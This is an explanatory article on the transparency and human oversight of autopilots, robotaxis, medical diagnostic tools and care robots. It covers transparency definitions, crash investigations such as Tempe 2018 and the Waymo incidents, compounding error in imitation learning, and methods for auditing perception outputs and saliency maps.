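# Transparency of Cyber-Physical-Social Systems: Autopilots, Medical Assistants and Mobile Robots under Human Oversight

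## What cyber-physical-social systems are and what transparency means for them

A cyber-physical-social system combines computation, physical machinery and people, and the engineers who model it treat the people as part of the system. Examples include a driverless taxi with its passenger and the pedestrians around it, a hospital ward where software proposes diagnoses to doctors, and a home where a robot looks after an older person. The machines in these systems sense the world, reason about it and act in it, usually close to people who did not design them and cannot see how they work. For such machines, transparency means giving a particular person honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that person can use.

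### From cyber-physical to cyber-physical-social

Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the older term, "cyber-physical system", in 2006, according to Manzoor's doctoral thesis, *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2017). The thesis traces the idea to Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines, organisms and societies. The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), from the US standards agency NIST, gives a working definition in which a cyber-physical system joins computation, communication, sensing and actuation (moving physical things) to a physical system to carry out functions that depend on timing, such as braking, where a correct decision does little good if it comes a second late. To qualify under the framework, a system must make decisions and must either measure the physical world or act on it, but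 it need not do both.

Most such systems run on a feedback loop. Manzoor divides the loop into a goal, a sensor that reads the current state, a comparison of that state with the goal, a decision about how to correct the difference, and an actuator that applies the correction. A lane-keeping car measures its distance from the centre, computes a correction, turns the wheels and measures again.

In a cyber-physical-social system, as Manzoor describes it, engineers model people as basic units of the system, including how they think and interact. In the older approach, engineers placed people outside the control loop, where they either chose the goal or interfered with the system. They treated a driver's tug on the steering wheel much like a gust of wind, as a disturbance for the controller to cancel.

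Mismatches between an autopilot's actual state and the state the pilot believed it to be in have led to multiple crashes, according to *A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems* (Damm, Hess and colleagues, 2024). A model of only the airframe and the autopilot cannot represent this fault, since both may be working exactly as designed. The model must also include what the pilot believes.

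Wang (2010), in *The Emergence of Intelligent Enterprises*, proposed replacing the term "cyber-physical system" with "cyber-physical-social system", but usage never settled. Yilma, Panetto and Naudet (2021), in *Systemic formalisation of Cyber-Physical-Social System (CPSS)*, reviewed 122 papers and found eleven rival terms, including "human-in-the-loop cyber-physical system". They also found that researchers at first treated people as outside the system, then as sources of data (through the sensors in their smartphones, for example), and more recently as components. Their own formal definition requires at least one physical component that senses and actuates, one cyber component that computes and one social component, with interactions between them. They expect future machines to have a social component of their own, able to detect the emotional and cognitive responses of people nearby. A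 taxi can form a cyber-physical-social system with its passengers without meeting this much stronger condition.

The border between cyber-physical-social systems and ordinary cyber-physical systems is blurred. In the abstract of *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Griffor, Greer and colleagues already list human components alongside digital and physical ones. The word "social" is best read as a commitment about how to model a system, not as a label for a separate kind of machine.

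### Three machines and the people around them

The robotaxi is the best documented of the three running examples. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a car that senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software predicts what other road users will do, chooses a path, and then steers, accelerates and brakes. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) reports that these cars had driven more than 170 million miles with riders but no human driver by the end of 2025. The car is an automated driving system (ADS), which means it performs the whole driving task within its stated conditions, whereas a driver-assistance feature needs constant human supervision. Passengers use the car without driving it, while pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers encounter it, usually without having consented.

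The aircraft autopilot is an older, related system with a different division of labour. It reads instruments such as the altimeter and moves the control surfaces to hold the altitude or heading the pilots select. Trained pilots supervise it from the cockpit and can disconnect it.

Medical assistants come in two forms. The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023) separates technology embedded in physical systems, such as surgical robots, from technology that supports decisions, such as an AI diagnostic tool built into medical equipment. The diagnostic tool, the main example here, takes in patient measurements and information entered by staff, computes a likely diagnosis and displays it. It does not move anything, and a clinician decides on the treatment, so the loop from sensing to action runs through a person. The tool counts as cyber-physical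 on NIST's terms because it measures the physical world and makes decisions. A surgical robot closes the loop more directly, with instruments inside the patient's body and a surgeon in charge.

Damm and colleagues warn that a wrong automatic diagnosis can lead to fatal treatment unless experts can understand its basis and question it. They also ask how anyone can know whether staff entered all the relevant facts about the patient, a problem that seeing inside the software cannot solve by itself.

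The third machine is a mobile care robot in an older person's home. It has to find its way between rooms, detect whether the person has fallen or missed a dose of medicine, and decide whether to speak, approach or call for help. The resident uses it, a relative or care worker may supervise it, and visitors encounter it. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) rates robots and AI agents on four dimensions (cyber, physical, social and thinking) and treats the social one as the most critical for governance, because people form expectations of such systems and come to depend on them. The social dimension sets the care robot apart from a robotaxi, which is heavier and faster but which few passengers will grow attached to.

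Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, supervise, interrupt or overrule a system. The people around these machines have these abilities to different degrees. A pilot has all four, at least in principle. A clinician has considerable power over a diagnostic tool because they can overrule it by ignoring it, but the value of that power depends on how good their reasons are. A pedestrian in front of a robotaxi may understand what the car is about to do but have no way to stop it.

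### Three ways to build the loop

Engineers divide a machine's path from sensing to action in three main ways, and how much an outsider can understand about the machine depends heavily on which one they choose.

A modular pipeline has separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction adds the paths those objects will probably take, planning picks a trajectory for the machine, and control converts the trajectory into steering and braking commands. Each part passes its result to the next in a format defined by engineers, so an inspector can read the list of objects, the predicted paths and the plan. If the car hit a cyclist, the inspector can check whether the cyclist was on the list. However, these results do not show how each part produced them. The perception part, for example, is usually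 a neural network, and the list of objects does not show why the network labelled a given shape a cyclist.

An end-to-end model is a single network trained to turn sensor data into actions, without intermediate outputs defined by hand. Such a network is a policy, meaning a learned function that turns observations into actions. An inspector can read its inputs and outputs, but the activations in between, which are the numbers the network's internal units produce for a given input, have no labels. *Waymo's EMMA* (Hwang, 2025) presents a research model close to this type, which turns camera video and routing text into waypoints, the points the car should pass through next.

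A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and text and produces the actions of a robot or vehicle, sometimes with written reasoning. Hwang extends EMMA to write driving rationales as well. Unlike a classic pipeline or a plain end-to-end network, such a model gives an inspector sentences about the scene and the decision. These are the easiest of all these outputs to read, but the hardest to judge, because a network can produce a sensible sentence and a sensible action without the sentence having led to the action.

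Real products mix modular and end-to-end designs. Waymo, for example, contrasts its system with the pure form of each. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, a vision-language model, handles rare situations that require some knowledge of the world. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for instance, this component can signal that the car should turn around even if the lane beside the fire is clear. A third component, the decoder, uses the output of both to predict traffic and generate trajectories. The components pass each other embeddings, which are long lists of learned numbers, but the system also produces objects, semantic attributes and road elements in readable form. A separate onboard validation layer checks each trajectory the decoder generates.

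This arrangement gives inspectors far more to read than an end-to-end network alone would, though the description comes from Waymo, which sells the rides. The system passes along embeddings as well as readable objects, so even a complete and correct list of objects may leave out part of what shaped the decision. The large models that Waymo trains also do not fit in a car, so engineers distil them into smaller "student" models that imitate them. An inspector who studied only the large model would not have examined the student model that drives the car.

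### What transparency means

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, set out the draft of IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. They define transparency as the transfer of information to a stakeholder from the system or its designers. The information must be honest, which they take to exclude anything false or deceptive, must bear on the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and must have a level of abstraction and a form that are meaningful to the recipient. Because designers count as a source, user manuals and records of development decisions can contribute to transparency, as can anything the machine displays.

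The same draft defines explainability as the extent to which non-experts can access a system's internal state and decision-making. It is a subset of transparency. A complete sensor log may make a robotaxi more transparent to an accident investigator without making it more explainable to a passenger.

Other writers use "transparency" to mean nearly the opposite. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart distinguish seeing into a technology, which is what IEEE 7001 concerns, from seeing through it. Philosophers of technology call a good surgical instrument transparent because the surgeon using it attends to the tissue and forgets the instrument. The two kinds of transparency can conflict in a machine that people operate, since every message about its inner state draws attention away from the task.

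Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, argue that transparency for physical machines must cover decisions made in real time from sensor readings, whereas older frameworks dealt with static outputs. They also call for disclosing the state of the hardware, a requirement with no counterpart in purely digital AI. For example, a care robot with a failing wheel motor may behave strangely for reasons that cannot be found in its software.

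Discussions of transparency often run together four things that can come apart. Suppose a robotaxi stops on an empty street.

- Access to information is a matter of who gets what. The manufacturer may hand over the sensor logs, the code and the network's weights, or it may hand over nothing. Someone who receives all of it may still have no idea why the car stopped.
- Interpretability is the degree to which a person can work out what the internal parts of a model represent and how they produce its output. A researcher might find that a certain pattern of activations goes with pedestrians, and that a life-size figure on a poster set it off.
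- Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the action. If the car's screen reads "waiting for pedestrian", the message is faithful if the supposed pedestrian caused the stop. It is unfaithful if the validation layer had rejected the trajectory for some unrelated reason. Reading the message cannot settle which, so researchers have to run experiments.
- Human understanding is what ends up in somebody's head. The passenger may correctly conclude that the car has made a mistake and will move off shortly, or may wrongly conclude that it has spotted a person whom nobody else can see.

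A passenger may understand an explanation that is false, and a faithful explanation may make sense only to its programmer. The IEEE definition covers access by requiring the transfer of information, and understanding by requiring that the information take a meaningful form. It covers faithfulness only partly, because a designer can, without meaning to deceive anyone, pass on a machine-written explanation that misdescribes the causes.

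Winfield and colleagues ran into these gaps while drafting the standard. They report discussing whether a plain log is enough or whether people need an explanation, which is always an interpretation and can introduce its own errors. They also leave open whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part and still not understand the behaviour that emerges. And they cite evidence that explanations can make people over-confident in a model, so more information does not reliably improve oversight.

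### Who needs it

A machine can be transparent only to particular people, because information has to suit the person who receives it. Winfield and colleagues name five groups, and the standard sets separate graded levels of transparency for each.

Users need to predict what the machine will do. A resident with a care robot, for example, might ask it "why did you do that?" or, better still, what it would do if the resident fell. The general public and bystanders need to know that they are dealing with a machine and what it records about them. Safety certifiers need evidence that the manufacturer has tested the system properly, which in more demanding cases includes source code and the origin of the training data. Accident investigators need a record of the events that led up to the accident and, ideally, of the machine's internal decision process just before it. Lawyers and expert witnesses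 have to interpret what the investigators found, and may also want to know how the company manages quality and whether it assessed ethical risks beforehand.

A system that scores high on transparency for one group may score low for others. The groups' interests can also conflict. For example, a detailed recording that helps an investigator can also capture the faces of passers-by.

The scheme fits medicine less well than it fits road traffic. It classes users as non-experts, but a clinician is an expert in the patient's disease, though rarely in the software that diagnosed it. The patient is even harder to classify, being not quite a user of the diagnostic tool but much more than a bystander. NIST has a category for such a person, the human whom the system measures and acts upon.

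## Why joining perception, reasoning and action creates distinct safety questions

A wrong diagnosis on a screen does not affect a patient until a clinician acts on it, and a clinician with doubts can order another test first. When a robotaxi's software makes a comparable mistake, the car moves, usually before anyone could have read an explanation. Once a model's output is a movement, there is very little time to check it, and some of its effects are permanent. Each movement also changes what the sensors detect next, so one error can lead to others. People nearby adapt to the machine too, for instance by no longer watching it closely.

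### The time budget

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her.

At 17 mph a car covers 7.6 metres per second, so half a second of delay anywhere between the camera and the brakes adds 3.8 metres to its stopping distance. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so at 6 mph the car had only about 12% of the energy it had at 17 mph. In Waymo's computer model, a fully attentive human driver hits the child at about 14 mph, with 68% of the energy left. If the car and the human both brake hard, at a steady 7 metres per second squared, braking about 0.3 seconds earlier accounts for the whole difference. No human supervisor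 can review a decision in that time, so any check has to happen earlier, during testing, or be done by other software in the car.

Waymo presents the lower impact speed as evidence of a safety benefit. Its earlier post *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) explains that the company's model of human responses starts timing when something surprises the driver. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that such models leave out what a careful driver does before the surprise. A child stepping out between cars is ordinary at school drop-off time, and a competent driver slows down in advance. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports his related observation that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

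Arithmetic supports the objection. Under steady braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount with every metre. The Waymo car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by 253 (17² − 6²). A car that began braking at the same spot, just as hard, but from 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the child, because 15² is only 225. This calculation does not reconstruct the crash, since the speeds are rounded and the child was also moving, but it shows how much a little caution can help before there is anything to react to.

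The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) that the child had run from behind a double-parked SUV. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gave a somewhat different account based on video. Its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describe five cars queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth and ran between it and the SUV in front.

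The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* therefore suggests that the car was probably speeding moments before the impact. The NTSB's preliminary findings do not give the car's speed as it left the zone or determine a probable cause. NHTSA opened its own investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school.

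Fleet statistics are not enough to answer that question, because a fleet can have a good average and still drive too fast past schools. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an insurance industry research institute, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police.

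### Actions that cannot be taken back

A chatbot can correct a wrong sentence in its next message, but a moving machine usually cannot undo a wrong action. Even a manoeuvre that looks cautious can do permanent harm.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet as it moved to the kerb, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). Clearing the lane after a collision is usually sensible, but it was terrible here because a person was under the car. In Santa Monica, by contrast, the Waymo car stopped in its lane almost at once and moved to the kerb only after a remote employee had given it directions.

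The closest a road vehicle can come to undoing an action is to stop. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a surgical robot that freezes halfway through a cut may leave the patient worse off than one that finishes. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which action is safest in each state, and the machine has to recognise the state correctly. An explanation given after an accident may prevent another one, but it comes too late to help anyone already hurt.

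### How small errors grow

Engineers often train robots by imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats the recordings as a set of situations with correct answers. When the policy acts, it can run into a problem that researchers call compounding error. Suppose it learned to steer from people who stayed near the centre of the lane. A slight error takes the car towards the edge, where the recordings contain few examples, so the next action is likely to be worse and take the car even further from the centre.

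Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that a policy trained to imitate an expert takes, on average, at most eT² more bad steps per run than the expert, where T is the number of steps in a run and e is the policy's average error rate per step in situations the expert would encounter. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, for example, the chance of an error somewhere in the run is at most about one in ten. If that error comes at the first step and the policy never recovers, one run in ten has 100 bad steps, so the average is 10 per run, which equals eT².

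The ceiling is much lower for a policy that has also trained on the states it reaches itself. The standard method is data aggregation, or DAgger. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a repeated cycle: the learned policy runs, the expert gives the right action for each state it reached, and the policy trains again with those answers added to its data. If the policy learns to get back on course with little further loss, each error adds about one unit to the total and the ceiling is eT, here 0.1. Doubling the length of the task doubles this ceiling but quadruples the one for a policy trained only on the expert's states.

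Both figures are bounds, and a real policy may do better by drifting back to the centre of the lane without help. Spreading the errors evenly over the run, instead of putting them all at the start, lowers the worst case from about 10 to about 5. The bounds also depend on assumptions. The eT² analysis suits discrete choices, where a policy either matches the expert or does not, but steering angles are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the physical system is stable, so eT² may not be an upper bound for a steering policy.

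Other results are more reassuring. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites work by Foster and colleagues showing that, for discrete actions, changing the training objective can remove the penalty for longer tasks. In the experiments of *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), error grew strongly with task length under behaviour cloning and less under DAgger. The paper suggests that the main source of the error may be a mismatch between what the model can represent and what the expert does. If so, more demonstrations alone would not fix it.

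Many robots predict a sequence of movements and carry out up to a second of it without using any new observation. The usual explanation again involves compounding error, since fewer decisions supposedly leave fewer openings for it. Zeng and colleagues tested this on four simulated and two real tasks. Compounding error mattered, but a bigger factor was that the experts relied on memory, while the policies received only the last frame or two. Once policies had a long enough history, those that used new observations most often did best. Carrying out movements without new observations can also mislead anyone inspecting the robot, because the image that explains a movement may be a second old.

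### Tempe, second by second

The best documented example of these problems acting together is the crash of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona. A Volvo SUV running an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, outside a crosswalk. A human operator sat in the driver's seat. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

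| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
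| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering plan no longer works; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

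The sensors detected her early, but the software did not keep track of her movement. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It instead assumed a typical goal for the new class, such as following the lane for a vehicle or a bicycle, and treated an "other" object as stationary. It therefore never recognized that she was walking steadily across the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

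Uber deliberately delayed braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required more than 7 metres per second squared of deceleration, or too abrupt a change in deceleration, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car travelled nearly 19 metres in that second. By then, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the software was designed not to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

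So the plan relied on the operator. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up with one second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

### Faults that arise between components

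The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address their complacency, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The list is long because any of several changes could have prevented the death.

Volvo, for example, had fitted the car with its own emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the automated system was driving, because engineers had not yet made the two systems work together. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands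 from the two systems.

The one-second delay and the human operator had a similar problem. The delay was partly meant to give the operator time to act, but the car made no sound when the delay began. The alert came a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact. Each half of this arrangement is defensible if the other half works, since a developmental system needs protection against false alarms and an alert operator can cover for it. But Uber had removed the second operator from its cars some months earlier and rarely checked the videos of those who remained. It also trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, while its software had no category for them. An inspector who examined only the software, or only the operator's training, could have missed this mismatch.

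Uber changed most of this before it resumed testing in December 2018. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block, and braked hard even when it could only reduce the impact. Volvo's automatic braking stayed on, two people rode in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. NHTSA now requires crash reports from companies that run automated cars, and Waymo filed its report on the Santa Monica collision five days after it happened.

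Robotaxis no longer have an operator in the driver's seat, but people remain part of the system. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January 2026 in which a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children, as the law requires. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, although the red lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove past. The car was right to stop and its request for help was reasonable, but the assistant, whose job was to prevent errors, introduced one.

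People can also misreport which part of the system was in control. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman, the driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Scripps News' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* reports that the NTSB concluded he had overridden the software by flooring the accelerator. Such conflicting accounts are one reason investigators want recorders.

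### How much of this is ordinary safety engineering

A sceptic could reply that railway and chemical engineers would recognise nearly everything in the Tempe report. They have long known about stopping distances, backup systems, conflicting commands and badly timed alarms. Automation complacency is an old problem too. The NTSB cites studies of it in air traffic control and aviation, and its own 1997 report on a ship that ran aground. Those studies also found that people detect failures less well when failures are rare, so making a machine more reliable can make its supervisor more likely to miss the failures that remain.

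The sceptic is largely right about Tempe. The one-second delay, the rule that discarded motion history and the decision to switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking were all explicit design choices that a thorough hazard analysis could have caught. Choosing a speed near a school is also a familiar problem, even if the software that now sets it is new.

Learned components add difficulties that the traditional methods handle less well. An engineer can test a brake against a required deceleration, but nobody can write down exactly which patterns of laser reflections indicate a pedestrian, or list in advance the inputs a trained classifier will get wrong. In Tempe, the labels kept changing for more than four seconds while the system reported no fault.

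Reliability figures from the test bench are also harder to apply on the road. Engineers can measure a valve's failure rate under the right conditions and use it in a larger calculation, but a learned policy's error rate depends on the situations its own actions lead to. This is why e, which is measured on the expert's route, can be so misleading. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* supports an earlier finding by Block and colleagues that the instability comes from feedback between an imperfect policy and the physical system, rather than from the physical system alone. Control engineers have dealt with unstable feedback for a century, but they could usually write down the controller's equations and analyse them. With a trained network, even the choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, can affect how well the policy drives.

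Repairs to a neural network are also harder to confirm. Uber's engineers could read the rule about motion history, rewrite it and check the new version. Retraining a network to fix one behaviour may alter others, so evidence that the repair worked has to come from testing and from driving on public roads.

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how long that can take. The company said it had fully deployed corrective software by 17 November 2025. A year later, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents came after the fix. That does not prove that a learned component was at fault, since a person gave the wrong answer in the Austin incident in January, which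 also came after the fix.

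## Inspecting what the system perceives

An investigator who wants to know why a robotaxi passed a school bus or hit a pedestrian must first establish how the software interpreted the scene. In the Cruise crash, for example, Yang and colleagues attribute the car's decision to pull over to perception software that had misclassified the situation. Whether an outsider can trace such an error depends on which intermediate results the system produces and whether those results affected its behavior.

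### From sensor readings to a scene

A modular pipeline condenses camera, lidar and radar data in steps. A detector turns each frame into a list of objects, each with a class such as "cyclist", a box giving its position and size, and a confidence score. A tracker links entries across frames, so that a cyclist seen in successive frames counts as one object with a speed and a history. An occupancy map divides the ground into cells and gives each cell a probability that something is there, without classifying it. A care robot with no category for a dropped blanket can therefore still mark the floor under it as blocked.

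These outputs reveal different faults. In Tempe, the object lists would have shown an inspector the changing labels, but only the tracks would have shown the lost motion history. Occupancy maps can mislead when their cells are too large. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) found that a common test with half-metre cells reported collisions even for paths that human drivers had driven. The false collisions disappeared when the test used finer cells and rotated the car's outline to match its heading.

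An end-to-end model has no object list to read, so engineers add decoders, which are small extra networks that turn the model's activations into boxes, lane lines or occupancy maps. Tesla works this way. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team, explained in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025) that the driving network no longer has an explicit perception step. Engineers can prompt it for objects, traffic lights or 3D occupancy, but he described everything except the control actions as auxiliary. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) he added that when the car does something wrong, engineers can use these outputs to find what the network failed to understand. That only works if the action depended on the same information that the decoder displays. (Researchers can also fit a decoder to a finished network, a method called probing, which the next section covers.)

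### Whether the planner uses the scene on the screen

PARA-Drive can produce a display that its planner does not use. The planner uses a grid of learned numbers laid out over the ground around the car, along with the route command and sometimes the car's own motion. Separate decoders use the same grid to produce the road map, the predicted paths of other road users and the occupancy map. After training, engineers can switch these decoders off to save computing time, or run them only for safety checks or the user's screen, without changing the planned path.

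A passenger in such a car might see a cyclist on the screen and feel the car steer around her. The display and the car's path agree because both come from the same grid, but deleting the cyclist from the display would not change the path. The decoder can also miss a cyclist whom the planner avoids.

The decoders affect the planner during training because they force the shared grid to hold information about the scene. When Weng and colleagues trained a similar design without the occupancy task, the average path error rose from 0.57 to 0.82 metres and the collision rate from 0.20% to 0.64%. The benefit varies between designs. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) reports that a planner called TransFuser had a planning score of 83.6 with extra perception training and 82.6 without it. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End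 Driving Planners?* (2026) found that compressing the scene representation before it reached the planner made driving in simulation more robust, so a more detailed internal picture does not always improve driving.

To test whether a planner uses an output, an inspector can first check for a connection from the output to the planner. If there is none, as in PARA-Drive, the planner does not use the output. If there is one, the inspector has to change the output, hold everything else fixed and see whether the plan changes.

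Yin, Kan and Watzenig (2025), in *MAP*, masked the tracking output of UniV2X, a driving model that also receives data from roadside sensors. The collision rate rose from 0.34% to 0.74%, but the average path error barely changed, from 3.46 to 3.43 metres. Path error alone would have suggested that the planner ignored the tracks. The reported collision rates move in steps of about 0.15 percentage points, so the increase probably comes from a handful of extra collisions and may be partly chance. Still, path error is a poor measure of whether the planner uses the tracks, because most driving consists of continuing in the same direction, and a few centimetres near a pedestrian matter more than a metre on an empty road.

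Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, remove one detected object at a time. If f(Q, e) is the planned path, given the set of objects Q and the car's own state e, the planner's reliance on object i is

rᵢ = ‖f(Q, e) − f(Q without i, e)‖,

the distance between the plans with and without it. A large rᵢ is fine for the car in front and worrying for a parked trailer well off the road. The method therefore also scores whether each object could physically matter, using its class, its overlap with the car's path and the time to a possible collision. In SparseDrive, a published end-to-end planner, objects that could matter had 9.5 times as much influence on average as objects that could not. In some individual frames, though, an irrelevant object shifted the plan as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the standard error scores by less than 0.1 metres, so those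 scores would not have revealed the problem.

CADET takes its list of objects from the planner's own perception, so a pedestrian the system never detected cannot appear in the audit. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, instead insert a hypothetical object at many points on the ground and record where it would change the planner's action. For a braking controller, this sensitive area is a corridor ahead of the car, and its length depends on speed. Their system then examines the area at high resolution, along with the detections that the current action depends on. On three driving datasets, it chose the same action as full high-resolution perception in about 98% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. An inspector could also use a map of the sensitive area to decide which missed objects deserve attention. The search can overlook some cases because it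 tries one object of fixed size and closing speed at a time, and full high-resolution perception can itself miss objects.

Readable outputs can also affect what a system does without feeding its planner. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo's cars, like Tesla's, run on a model trained end to end. But Waymo uses the objects and road elements its system identifies for safety checks while the car is driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the onboard validation layer compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws. If a listed cyclist can lead this layer to veto a path, the list affects how the car drives, unlike a list that is only displayed. Waymo calls the layer independent, but to the extent that it relies on the same object list, it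 will miss whatever the list omits.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map showing which pixels most affect a network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient. For an image with pixel values xᵢ and an output score f(x), the saliency of pixel i is

Sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|,

or how fast the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. Suppose f is the braking force that a driving network requests. If the gradient at one pixel is 0.02, brightening the pixel by 5 units raises the request by about 0.1. A bright patch over a pedestrian then means that small changes there would alter the braking more than small changes elsewhere.

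A gradient map shows which pixels would most affect the network's score if changed slightly, which is not quite the same as showing that the pedestrian caused the braking. Once the score for a person is high, it may level off, and the gradient can be close to zero exactly where the evidence is strongest. Integrated gradients addresses this by adding up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the network's late, coarse feature maps, while occlusion blurs one patch at a time and measures the drop in the score. These methods often produce different maps for the same image, so researchers need ways to test which maps to trust.

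One test of an explanation method replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and checks whether the method's maps change. Adebayo and colleagues proposed it in 2018 and found that guided backpropagation, then a popular method, produced much the same map for a randomised network as for a trained one, because it was largely tracing edges in the image. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of photographs of diseased crops, found that the problem persists. It compared maps before and after randomising the network's final classifier. Grad-CAM's maps changed a great deal, with a correlation of 0.39, but SmoothGrad's changed much less, with a correlation of 0.75. A map has to change in this test to count as an explanation of the model, though *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass and still be uninformative.

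The deletion test checks whether the marked pixels affect the model's confidence. The tester removes the highest-ranked part of the image, then the next, and plots the confidence after each removal. If the map is good, confidence falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. The tester compares this curve with one made by removing patches in random order.

The result depends heavily on how image patches are removed. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven kinds of map on a breast MRI classifier with three possible answers. When they painted patches black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and random order 0.355, so the map looked barely better than random order. When they made the network ignore the patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random order 0.512, so the map looked good. The black was far darker than anything in the real scans and probably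 disrupted the network wherever they put it. A three-answer model that gave the same output for every damaged image would average about 0.333, close to all the scores in the black-patch test.

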